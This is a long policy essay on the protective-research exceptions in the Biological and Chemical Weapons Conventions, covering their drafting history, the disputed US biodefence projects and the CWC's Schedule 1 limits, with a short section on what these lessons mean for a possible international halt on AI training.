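# Defensive research exceptions in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and their lessons for AI training halts

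## What do the two conventions ban, and why is protective work exempt?

Nearly all states have renounced disease and poison as weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Both bans are broad, but the drafters deliberately allowed members to keep handling even the most dangerous pathogens and chemicals, as long as the work is for medicine, industry or protection against attack. Work of the last kind, such as developing vaccines, detectors, masks and treatments, is said to serve "protective purposes".

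### The two treaties

For most of the twentieth century, international law banned only the use of these weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas and bacteriological warfare, but a number of governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. The Protocol did not ban development or production, so states could lawfully build biological arsenals, as the lawyer Barry de Vries points out in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026). By the Second World War, several major powers had biological programmes, and Japan used biological agents in occupied China.

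In 1969 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first and leaving the harder question of chemical weapons for later, which broke the deadlock over a wider ban. According to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, most delegations received the proposal coldly until President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons on 25 November of that year. Nixon kept defensive research going. The Soviet Union objected that a treaty on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race, but changed its position in March 1971. That August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

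Under Article I, the core of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member promises never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons of the kind that living things produce) in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Other articles require members to destroy any of these items they hold or convert them to peaceful use, and forbid members to pass them on or help anyone else acquire them. The text does not expressly ban use, because the negotiators were reluctant to create a rival to the Geneva Protocol. Members have since agreed, at the review conferences they hold about every five years, that use would still violate Article I.

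Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' reference page, *Biological Weapons Convention*, lists 189 members and four more states that have signed but not ratified. The latest to join were Comoros and Kiribati, whose accessions CBW Events (2025) recorded in February and May 2025.

The CWC came two decades later, opening for signature on 13 January 1993 and entering into force on 29 April 1997. Its members give up developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own, together with the plants that made them. The treaty has 193 members, according to the OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*. OPCW (2025) lists four states that remain outside it: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which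 have done neither.

The largest practical difference between the two treaties is that the CWC has a body to check compliance and the BWC does not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, collects declarations from CWC members and sends inspectors to check them. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2021), an introductory note for the United Nations, that the whole BWC is barely half as long as the one CWC article that sets up the OPCW. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only a few years older than the BWC, relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check its members' conduct, so the BWC's lack of such a body was not simply the custom of the time.

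A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Council has never investigated such a complaint, and any of its five permanent members could veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Members negotiated a binding verification protocol through the later 1990s, but the talks ended in 2001 when the United States blocked the text. A working group that members set up in 2022 is considering verification again, along with six other topics, and its tenth session will open on 7 December 2026. Richard Guthrie's account of the August session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), reports that delegations had formally agreed on about nine-tenths of a draft report. The American delegation was still raising questions about the words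 "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

### A test of purpose

Both treaties define what they ban by purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, an agent is lawful or unlawful depending on why someone holds it. A vial of a deadly pathogen is lawful in a laboratory developing a vaccine against the disease, but the same vial breaches the BWC in a plant preparing weapons. Analysing the contents could not distinguish the two cases.

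The CWC similarly counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Both treaties also require the types and quantities of agent, which an outsider might be able to see, to fit the claimed purpose. Testing a vaccine, for example, takes only small amounts of the pathogen, so a warehouse full would not fit that purpose.

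Because the BWC defines what it bans by purpose, it covers agents that did not exist when it was written. A list of forbidden agents would have been simpler to read and far simpler to enforce, since an inspector can identify a substance in a sample but not an intention. But diplomats finished the text in 1971, and genetic engineering began the next year, when researchers in California joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube. A list from 1971 would have omitted everything that followed, and members could have updated it only by amending the treaty, which they had never done in the half-century up to Tuzmukhamedov's note. In August 2026, the chair of the BWC working group drew attention to reports of AI systems designing viruses not previously seen in nature. Under the purpose test, Article I already covers such viruses if someone makes them for a hostile purpose.

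The same reasoning applied to the chemical treaty. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a quarterly edited by the biochemist Matthew Meselson and the arms control scholar Julian Perry Robinson, pointed out that the CWC covers even toxic chemicals that are still unknown.

A list of banned agents would also block legitimate work. German forces used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, but waterworks use it to make drinking water safe, and hospitals have to grow dangerous bacteria to diagnose patients. A flat ban on named agents would have shut down this kind of work unless the drafters had added exceptions for medicine and industry, and an exception for medicine is already a test of purpose. According to Rissanen, the BWC's drafters recognised that the items they wanted to ban had legitimate peaceful uses. A treaty that closed off ordinary biology would also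 have had little to offer poorer states. Article X of the BWC promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful ends, and many poorer states still press richer ones to do more to honour it.

The CWC sorts chemicals by risk into lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what OPCW inspectors should visit. Schedule 1 chemicals, mostly warfare agents with little civilian use, are under the tightest limits, but members may still keep small, capped amounts for protective work. A poison that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone holds it as one. The purpose test keeps the ban from going out of date, and the schedules give inspectors something definite to count, so this combination looks like a better design than the BWC's, which has only the purpose test.

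Defenders of that test do not deny its weakness, which is that it depends on what the permitted purposes mean and on whether a state is honest about its own. The BWC gives a few examples of "peaceful purposes" but does not define the term. The 1994 editorial called the general purpose criterion "the heart of the Convention", but gave most of its space to law enforcement, a permitted purpose in the CWC that the negotiators had failed to define and that a determined government might interpret very broadly.

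### Why protection stayed lawful

The drafters allowed military defence as well as medicine and industry, partly because it would have been impossible to separate them. A vaccine against a disease that passes from cattle to people protects a vet and a soldier equally well, and the research behind it serves both. Tuzmukhamedov's list of activities that the words "prophylactic" and "protective" may cover includes antidotes, vaccines, methods of immunisation and treatment, protective gear and systems for filtering air and water. Most of these have civilian buyers. Defensive programmes as such are plainly lawful under the BWC, but how far the permission extends beyond these examples is harder to interpret.

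Exempting protective work was also a matter of fairness to states that kept their word. Under the Geneva Protocol, a government that feared biological attack could hold biological weapons of its own and threaten to retaliate with them. The BWC removed that option. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to take up these weapons again, and Tuzmukhamedov reads the phrase as giving up reciprocity altogether, so that a member may not respond with biological weapons even when attacked with them. Yet some states stayed outside the treaty, members might cheat, and there were no inspectors to catch them. That left governments with little to rely on except masks, medicines and warning systems, and few would have signed a treaty that banned those as well. Article VII also depends on someone having such defenses. It obliges members to help a state that the Security Council finds to have been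 endangered by a violation, and they could do little to help unless someone had already developed treatments.

Exempting protective equipment means exempting work with the agents themselves, because nobody can be sure a defence works until it has been tested against the real threat. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers must at some point expose vaccinated animals to the living pathogen. Engineers who build a detector have to show that it responds to the agent and not to the harmless dust and microbes in ordinary air. Mask makers need to know that the filter stops the actual poison and for how long. Harmless substitutes can be used for much of this testing, but only after someone has shown that they behave like the real agent, which requires some of that agent.

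The exemption's central difficulty is that much of what a defender learns is equally useful to an attacker. Researchers ask how much of a pathogen makes a person ill so they can decide how good a vaccine must be, and how long it survives in the open so they can decide where to place detectors. A weapons designer would start with the same questions and could use the same answers, trained staff and secure laboratories. De Vries argues more generally that the dual-use character of the life sciences, meaning that the same technique can heal or harm, complicates every attempt at oversight.

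Defensive and offensive programmes overlap only partly. Testing a mask does not require a stockpile of filled munitions, and large-scale production of a pathogen is hard to explain as vaccine research. The two kinds of programme become easier to distinguish as they grow. In the early stages, when a state is studying an agent and has built nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell them apart, and a state would describe its work as defensive whether or not that was true.

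The record on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Guthrie credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread in the half-century since it took effect, an outcome many commentators did not expect. Yet the Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty and was one of its three official custodian governments, ran a vast offensive programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation named Biopreparat, and disguised it as permitted work.

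### The same choice in a halt on AI training

Anyone who drafts an international pause in AI development will also have to choose between a list and a purpose test. Developers create an AI model in a training run, during which computers process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its results improve. The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A training halt would be an international agreement to stop training models above a set size or capability. A defensive exemption would be a clause allowing otherwise banned work whose stated purpose is protection, such as training a model to find and repair weaknesses in software. A ceiling in FLOP resembles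 a list of agents. Inspectors could apply it without asking what a run was for, but it would stop useful runs along with harmful ones, and it would miss a dangerous model that some later method produced with less computation. An exemption by purpose would spare the useful runs, but it would have the same problem as the vial, because a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's network so that the staff can fix it can also find that flaw for an attacker.

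## How much protective work does the Biological Weapons Convention allow?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has two paragraphs. Only the first, which covers biological agents and toxins, makes an exception for protective work. The second covers weapons and delivery equipment, and its wording differs enough that a project could satisfy one paragraph and breach the other. This difference became central to a legal dispute after the *New York Times* reported in September 2001 that American agencies had secretly copied parts of foreign weapons programmes to study the threat.

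### Two paragraphs, one exception

Paragraph 1 bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A state must be able to justify both the type of agent and the amount, so even a tiny quantity can violate the ban if the agent has no plausible defensive use.

The drafters set no numerical limit for this test, and members have not added one since. In 2002 the *Washington Post* asked the US Defense Department how it justified its work with live agents. The department replied that it set no quantitative thresholds and that its holdings were "generally small" (Leitenberg, 2004, *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*). That July, a senior Indian defence scientist had similarly said that India needed small amounts to develop safeguards and that no convention forbade it. Leitenberg, an arms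 control researcher at the University of Maryland, also mentions a specialist who thought that 50 or 100 pounds of agent would definitely indicate an offensive programme, but this is one expert's rule of thumb and has no legal force. A dedicated plant with a capacity measured in tons would leave little doubt about its purpose, but below that level much depends on the holder's explanation.

Paragraph 2 bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" that are "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It does not repeat the exception for protective and peaceful purposes, and its ban does not depend on quantity, so even one device that falls under it is unlawful.

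Members have built on both paragraphs through the final declarations they adopt by consensus at their review conferences. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists these "additional understandings and agreements" among the purposes of the conferences. Members have agreed that using biological weapons would violate Article I, and in 1991 they declared that open-air experiments with harmful pathogens or toxins are inconsistent with the article if they have no protective or other peaceful justification. By 2011 they had also agreed that Article I covers all agents and their components, whether natural, altered or artificial, and applies to every relevant advance in science.

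The declarations do much less to settle what counts as defence, because they repeat the phrase about justification without explaining it. At the review conference in late 2001, Brazil proposed that members pay special attention to ambiguous programmes and use consultation and inspection where necessary. According to Leitenberg, the draft final declaration did not include the proposal.

### The research clause that disappeared

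Article I's prohibitions begin with development and do not mention research, although Britain originally proposed banning some research too. A British working paper of August 1968, which Leitenberg quotes, called for a ban on research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and equipment. Civil health authorities would have had access to any research that led to allegations of a breach. Governments would also have had to open that research to international investigation if required, and to as much public scrutiny as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

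On 10 July 1969, the minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft treaty in Geneva. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the text. Members would have promised not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of banned items, but the draft had already dropped the provisions for health authorities' access and public scrutiny. A member that suspected a breach, including forbidden research, could have complained to the UN Security Council and asked for an investigation, and all members would have had to cooperate with the Secretary-General's investigators.

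The British clause would not have banned defensive research, because it also depended on purpose. A scientist who studied a disease's spread to build a detector would not have been aiming at production. But the clause would have covered work on a weapon before anyone had made anything, and given other states grounds to complain at that stage.

Some delegations thought even this too weak. On 26 August 1969 the delegate of the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) pointed out that these weapons pass through several stages between development and use, and asked for controls at some or all of them. He warned that without adequate control the prohibition would "remain purely fictitious" (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1969). The British draft provided for no routine controls, on the grounds that production of biological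 weapons would be hard to control in practice.

The treaty's final text stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, a British minister told Parliament that November, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates. The main difference he named was that the British version had expressly banned use and set up a complaints procedure for it. Britain's main effort that year had been to get use covered. Leitenberg attributes the omission of "research" to the American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text. Tuzmukhamedov records that the UN General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

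The exception also changed during drafting. The British draft of July 1969 allowed agents with an "independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes". The final version drops "independent" and adds "protective". Prophylaxis means preventing disease, so the added word makes it much clearer that the exception also covers masks, detectors and decontamination. Neither version had a peaceful-purposes exception in the equipment clause, so the difference between the two paragraphs is unlikely to be a drafting error.

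### What the United States had already allowed itself

The omission of research suited the United States, which had settled its own policy two years before the treaty text was final. In late October 1969, a review group chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, sent back a paper on chemical and biological warfare for changes. One change, according to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, was to clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive research and development.

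The supporting study, written by officials, agreed that the two overlapped. In a passage that Leitenberg reproduces, it said that even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research and development. The difference was one of emphasis, with a defensive programme concentrating on basic and exploratory research, warning devices, treatment and prevention, and an offensive one on mass production, turning agents into weapons and standardising new ones.

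Kissinger set out Nixon's decision on 25 November in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969). It confined American biological programmes to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation and safety measures. It also allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where this was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". Nixon's public statement the same day restricted research to defensive measures, and because the memorandum was top secret, the public did not learn of the exception. In January 2002 a Pentagon press statement still claimed that the United States had ceased "all offensive biological research" in November 1969.

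The qualification is reasonable, since nobody can design a vaccine or a filter without knowing what it has to stop, but the memorandum did not specify who would judge what was "necessary" or by what standard. Within about a year, American officials were disagreeing over what was necessary. The Army was moving scientists from its old weapons programme to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and its first list of "defensive" projects included developing virulent strains of new agents and then finding defences against them. One official said this sounded very much like what the Army had been doing before, according to press reports that Leitenberg cites.

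In March 1968 a British defence minister told Parliament that Britain did no work on "munitions for the spreading of diseases" and limited its effort to what was needed to devise a defence (Hansard, 1968). This policy allowed a wide range of research on pathogens but ruled out building munitions, which is close to the division that Article I later made between its two paragraphs.

American policy seems to have stayed near the same line for a time. A second White House memorandum, in December 1975, authorised "vulnerability studies". According to Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), it gave no express authority for creating new pathogens or weapons techniques to assess a threat. In May 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited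 research to make agents more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. The wording of paragraph 1 would allow such work if a protective purpose justified it. But Huxsoll's testimony shows how a senior defence official was prepared to describe his programme's limits to Congress twelve years before the disclosures.

### Clear Vision and the meaning of "designed"

The disclosures were awkward for the United States, which had rejected the draft verification protocol earlier that summer. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2024). On 4 September the *New York Times* described three secret projects, and much of what the public knows about them still comes from its reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad.

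Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, was the hardest of the three to reconcile with the treaty. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a contractor, Battelle, build copies of a small Soviet bomb designed to scatter bacteria. Testers filled the copies with harmless substitutes for the bacteria and studied how the bombs performed.

The project had critics inside the government before the public heard of it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who had advised Washington on biological weapons for four decades, heard a briefing on it as a member of a CIA advisory group. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) reports that Lederberg warned that the project raised questions of compliance and that outsiders who learned of it would suspect an offensive programme. He thought the CIA's director could not approve it alone. Another member added that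 American intelligence would treat such a project in any other country as prima facie evidence of an offensive programme. The White House then organised a review by several agencies, which approved the work as defensive over the objection of a State Department legal adviser. The work seems to have been under way for a couple of years by then.

Officials who thought the tests lawful argued that the United States had no offensive intention. The text of paragraph 2 partly supports them. It mentions "hostile purposes", and the engineers made the copies to measure a danger, so one could say that they had designed a test article. It also refers to "such agents", meaning those that paragraph 1 forbids, and these bomblets held only harmless substitutes. The practical argument is stronger still. People planning masks, detectors and medical supplies need to know how well a rival's weapon works, and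 intelligence officers who know that the rival once built it may be unable to tell from drawings.

Officials on the other side held that a weapon is by definition meant to do harm, so that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Enemark develops this into a textual argument, noting that the drafters wrote "designed" rather than "intended". A rifle used to stir a can of paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, paragraph 2 applies to an object because of how it was engineered, regardless of why its owner has it. It would even forbid a state to keep an old biological bomb in a government museum.

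James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the treaty was negotiated, supported that reading. He said the drafters had never meant to legitimise building delivery devices for defence, because states could then have developed every component of a weapon in the name of defence. His recollection deserves weight, though he gave it decades later and was a public critic of the American programme. Enemark also relies on the treaty's preamble, in which members declare themselves determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. The preamble gives the reading less support, since the CIA could reply that it was trying to reduce the same possibility.

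The critics have the stronger argument on Clear Vision. A faithful copy of a Soviet bomblet reproduces features that Soviet engineers chose for spreading disease, even if its filling is harmless. Defending the project also requires reading into paragraph 2 an exception that the drafters included only in paragraph 1. Leitenberg rejects the common comparison with needing a bullet to test a bulletproof vest, because bullets already exist and no treaty prohibits them.

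American law may have encouraged the officials who approved the tests. Congress made biological weapons a crime in 1990, and Enemark notes that the statute's definition of "for use as a weapon" excludes any "delivery system" held for protective or other peaceful purposes, an exception that paragraph 2 does not allow. The statute could protect an American engineer from prosecution at home, but a state cannot reduce its duties to other treaty members by passing a more permissive law.

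### Bacchus and Jefferson

Project Bacchus tested whether a terrorist group could buy equipment for a small anthrax plant, build it and run it without leaving signs that an intelligence service could detect. In 1999 and 2000, a team working for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency bought equipment on the open market, assembled a working plant and produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax.

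The case for Bacchus under paragraph 1 is good. The bacteria were harmless, the amount was small, and a government has an obvious protective interest in knowing whether it would spot such a plant. But Enemark thinks the project is "hard to square" with the text. He argues that the United States had assembled everything needed to produce biological weapons except a dangerous microbe, and so might have made equipment designed to use agents for hostile purposes. The reporters who disclosed the project noted that the plant could have made enough anthrax for a deadly attack.

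That argument reads paragraph 2 more broadly than its wording easily allows. The paragraph covers equipment designed to *use* agents, and a production plant makes them. The treaty also doesn't ban ordinary fermentation equipment just because much of it could be used to make something dangerous. The more serious worry about Bacchus is the precedent. Any government caught with a hidden plant could claim that it too was testing detection, and if the plant had so far produced only harmless bacteria, little in Article I would contradict that claim.

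Project Jefferson was a plan to make a biological agent, so the dispute over it is about paragraph 1. In 1997 Russian scientists published work on a genetically modified strain of anthrax that could overcome Russia's standard vaccine. American officials wanted to know whether it would also defeat the vaccine given to their own troops. Russia promised a sample but did not deliver it, and the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to have the strain recreated. Officials proposed to make a gram or less. The Defense Department gave its final approval in October 2001, after the press had reported the project.

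The difficulty here is the type of agent. Critics could argue that a strain modified to defeat a vaccine has no peaceful purpose in any quantity. According to Leitenberg's 2004 study, the Army's own medical institute had also earlier declined to repeat the Soviet-era work because it might infringe the treaty. But the strain already existed in a foreign laboratory, and soldiers were relying on a vaccine that might fail against it. Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, had made the general argument for such work in the 1980s, when senators questioned plans for a new test laboratory. To make sure that protective systems work, he wrote, "we must challenge them with known or suspected Soviet agents".

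Enemark concludes that the protective reading of Jefferson is probably the fairer one, though he retains some doubt about any military-linked effort to make anthrax resistant to the likeliest countermeasure. His conclusion seems right, because the threat was specific, the amount matched a laboratory test, and officials would learn from the result whether they needed a new vaccine. By the same criteria, the protective case is weaker for work disclosed later. The Army had been making small quantities of powdered anthrax at Dugway since 1969, reportedly killing much of it before use. Leitenberg asks why a harmless strain would not have served if most of the material was dead anyway. His question concerns the type of agent as well as the quantity, since a dangerous agent is harder to justify when a safe substitute would do.

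Other governments said little about this, partly because the attacks of 11 September came a week after the first report. Germany and Australia defended the American programme in Geneva, and Iran and China criticised it only mildly and indirectly. Some Europeans were privately uneasy. One official feared that other states would find it easier to pass off questionable work as biodefence, and added that the United States would have been the first to accuse another country if it had found a similar programme there.

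### Threats that nobody has yet made

Clear Vision and Jefferson both reproduced something that already existed. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans, the government began to plan research into what an attacker might do in future. Annual federal biodefence spending rose from 414 million dollars in 2001 to 7.6 billion in 2005, by Enemark's figures. Part of the money was for a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland, under the Department of Homeland Security.

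In February 2004 the centre's deputy director, George Korch, described its plans at a military pest management workshop in Florida. His slides listed a sequence of tasks, from acquiring and growing agents to packaging and dispersing them. They also included genetic engineering and exercises in which staff would play attackers. Three critics responded that year in *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2016), a commentary that the journal later put online. Leonard was the former treaty negotiator, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's medical institute and as a UN inspector in Iraq.

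According to Leitenberg's 2005 monograph, they thought that many of the planned activities, taken together, might amount to developing weapons "in the guise of threat assessment", and that at least some other states would very likely see them that way. They added that American intelligence agencies would judge a programme of this kind and size in any other country to be offensive. They also expected the work to prompt similar programmes abroad.

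Maureen McCarthy, a research director at Homeland Security, defended the plans in 2005. She argued that officials facing someone who wants to use a biological weapon have to understand how much material the attacker would need, how it might be delivered and how well it would work. "You can't answer them in a vacuum", she said of these questions. Her department conceded that biodefence now required research that would not have been acceptable before the anthrax letters, but insisted that it would stay within the treaty.

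Whether such work counts as development matters more under paragraph 2 than under paragraph 1. A state violates paragraph 2 if it develops a device designed to spread disease. Under paragraph 1, critics must show both that the state developed an agent and that the agent has no protective justification, because the exception covers developing an agent as well as keeping one. Leitenberg overstates the rule when he writes that the treaty forbids even the "development" of a pathogen in all circumstances. Computer studies of an imaginary attack produce neither an agent nor a device, so they fall outside both paragraphs, even if the results could help an attacker.

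Members have never agreed where research ends and development begins. Leitenberg's 2004 study offers a plausible boundary, under which experiments that join an agent to a munition or a dispersal device would count as development, presumably even when the testers use a harmless substitute for the agent. Clear Vision would count as development by this test, but Bacchus and Jefferson would not. Much of the new centre's programme, including the genetic engineering, might not count either.

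The larger problem is that defending against imagined threats removes the practical limit in NSDM 35. When a rival is known to have a particular strain, officials can explain why they need to test a vaccine against it. If they need only suppose that someone might one day create a strain, they can justify making almost anything, and the defender may be the first to create the danger. Enemark sees a double standard in how the United States judges other countries' research. In a 2005 report alleging that China kept parts of an offensive capability, the State Department warned that openly published Chinese military studies of airborne microbes could be applied to weapons, yet Korch's plans included similar work.

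Homeland Security then went further and began describing the BWC as a ban on "offensive biological weapons", in environmental documents from 2004 and in its budget request for 2006. Adding "offensive" implies that a defensive biological weapon could be lawful. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, objected, citing a 1989 Defense Department document that treated the development of delivery systems as a separate and prohibited activity. Homeland Security answered that later documents had superseded the 1989 document.

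Article I clearly allows states to hold agents for protection, but it has no category of defensive weapons, and one department's budget papers cannot create one. Leitenberg recalls that the Reagan administration tried in the 1980s to reinterpret the treaty limiting missile defences so that it could carry out tests the treaty forbade. The Senate and the Soviet Union objected, and the administration eventually withdrew the new reading. The Soviet government could object because it knew what the administration was proposing, whereas other BWC members learned of the three biodefence projects from a newspaper.

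Legal review was patchy even inside the American government. Only Clear Vision was brought to the National Security Council before the press reported on the projects, and the council's official responsible for biological weapons had not known of the other two. A Pentagon directive required the department's compliance groups to review such work, but according to Leitenberg none of them reviewed Bacchus. In 2005 the government still had no process for checking the whole biodefence programme against Article I, and the Defense Department opposed proposals to create one.

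## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention limit protective work?

Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson were hard to judge partly because the Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose test, but for the most dangerous chemicals it also limits how much a state may hold, where it may make them and how large the equipment may be. A state that exceeds these limits violates the treaty even if its motives are honest.

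### The permitted purposes

Under Article II(1)(a) of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993, text from the online law library PacLII), a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The second condition applies even when nobody doubts the holder's intention, so a ministry that wants nerve agent only for testing masks, but keeps a hundred times more than the tests could use, is holding chemical weapons.

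Article II(9) permits four groups of purposes. The first is peaceful work in industry, farming, research and medicine, and the second is protective work. The third is military use of toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel. The fourth is law enforcement, whose limits members have disputed for decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not define "protective", but the Chemical Weapons Convention limits protective purposes to those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Research on masks for firefighters at a chemical leak therefore qualifies, as does military work. The word "directly" should rule out keeping nerve agent to deter an attack, since deterrence protects people only indirectly. It is less helpful for judging research on threats that do not exist yet. A laboratory that invents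 a new poison to test whether existing masks stop it could claim a direct link to protection, and the treaty has no definition of "directly" that would refute the claim.

A separate clause covers munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm through the toxicity of these chemicals. Like the equivalent clause in the biological convention, it contains no protective exception, so a chemical version of Clear Vision would raise much the same dispute over what "designed" means.

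### What the figures add

The numerical limits, in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), apply only to Schedule 1 chemicals. Part VI first narrows the permitted purposes. A state may make or keep a Schedule 1 chemical for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, but not for ordinary industry, farming or law enforcement. It must also keep types and quantities "strictly limited" to what it can justify, a tighter wording than Article II's.

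The Convention also sets a national ceiling of one tonne for all Schedule 1 chemicals and all permitted purposes combined. A state may not hold more than that at any time, or acquire more than that in any year by making it, importing it or withdrawing it from old weapons stocks. If the Convention restricted only the purpose, a government with a large army could argue that it needed 50 tonnes for training and testing, and other states would have to dispute its estimate. With a ceiling, they need only show that it has more than a tonne. Without the yearly limit, a state could make several tonnes a year and claim to have used up most of it.

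A tonne of nerve agent could kill many people, but it is far less than a military stockpile. The eight states that declared chemical weapons had about 70,500 tonnes of the most serious category in total, and they withdrew only 2.9 tonnes for permitted purposes before destroying the rest (OPCW, 2025). States can also make fresh agent for testing, so legitimate demand may be higher, but the figure still suggests that the one-tonne ceiling is generous.

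Part VI also restricts where production may take place.

| Place | Purposes allowed | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The one-tonne national ceiling; no reaction vessel above 100 litres, and no more than 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
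| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

Limiting bulk production to one site prevents a state from spreading it over a dozen, each with its own plausible explanation. But a state could still build a factory big enough to supply a war and run it at a fraction of its capacity, staying under the one-tonne limit until it decided to cheat. The convention therefore limits the size of reaction vessels, the containers in which the chemicals are made, and bans production lines set up to run continuously. Inspectors can measure a vessel, and a government would need time to replace it with a bigger one.

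The rule for small laboratories is stricter for protective work than for medicine, even though the treaty guarantees every member's right to develop protection. A university that makes 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical while looking for a drug does not have to declare it, but a defence laboratory that makes the same amount to test a filter must do so at a declared site. The distinction makes sense, because protection is the purpose a weapons programme could most easily claim, and drafters of a defensive exemption for AI might want to copy it. But the exemption from declaration also covers research, so a dishonest government could describe protective or offensive work as research, keep each laboratory below 100 grams and report none of it. The one-tonne ceiling would still apply, but the OPCW would have no declarations from those laboratories to count towards it.

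Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members and only for the same four purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, and both also report the transfer in their yearly declarations, so the OPCW can check one account against the other. Members declared 29 such transfers for 2023. Sender and recipient both reported 28 of them, and only the recipient reported the other.

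Because of the duty to declare in advance, a government also cannot use the excuse that Bacchus suggested and say that a hidden plant exists only to study a threat. Protective production is lawful only at a site the OPCW already knows about, so a government caught making nerve agent at a secret plant has broken Part VI whatever it was studying.

### Six kilograms for testing masks

Suppose a government wants 6 kilograms of a Schedule 1 nerve agent in 2028 to test a new mask. It cannot use the exemption for small laboratories because the purpose is protective. It can use its single small-scale facility or, because the amount is below 10 kilograms, its one other protective facility.

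If it chooses the further facility and has to build it, it must send the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins. It must also reach an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will run. By early October 2027 it must declare which chemical it expects to make, how much, during which periods and for what purpose. By the end of March 2029 it must submit a second declaration of what actually happened, including how much of the chemical it made, by what method and from which listed ingredients; how much it used and why; any shipments and their recipients; the largest amount it stored at any time; and how much was left at the end of the year.

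Inspectors can check these figures against each other and against what they find on site. If the facility made 6 kilograms, used 4 in tests and sent 1 to another laboratory, 1 kilogram should remain. If they find only half a kilogram, the government has to explain where the rest went. The amount of ingredients used should also match the amount of agent made, and inspectors should find no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

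Under Part VI, inspectors at this facility also verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". This is the purpose test again, but inspectors can now check the declared purpose against the facility's records. If the records show a few dozen mask tests that used 300 grams in total, the claim to need 6 kilograms looks weak. But the treaty has no formula for how much agent a mask test requires, so a state that runs many tests, or says it does, can defend a larger figure.

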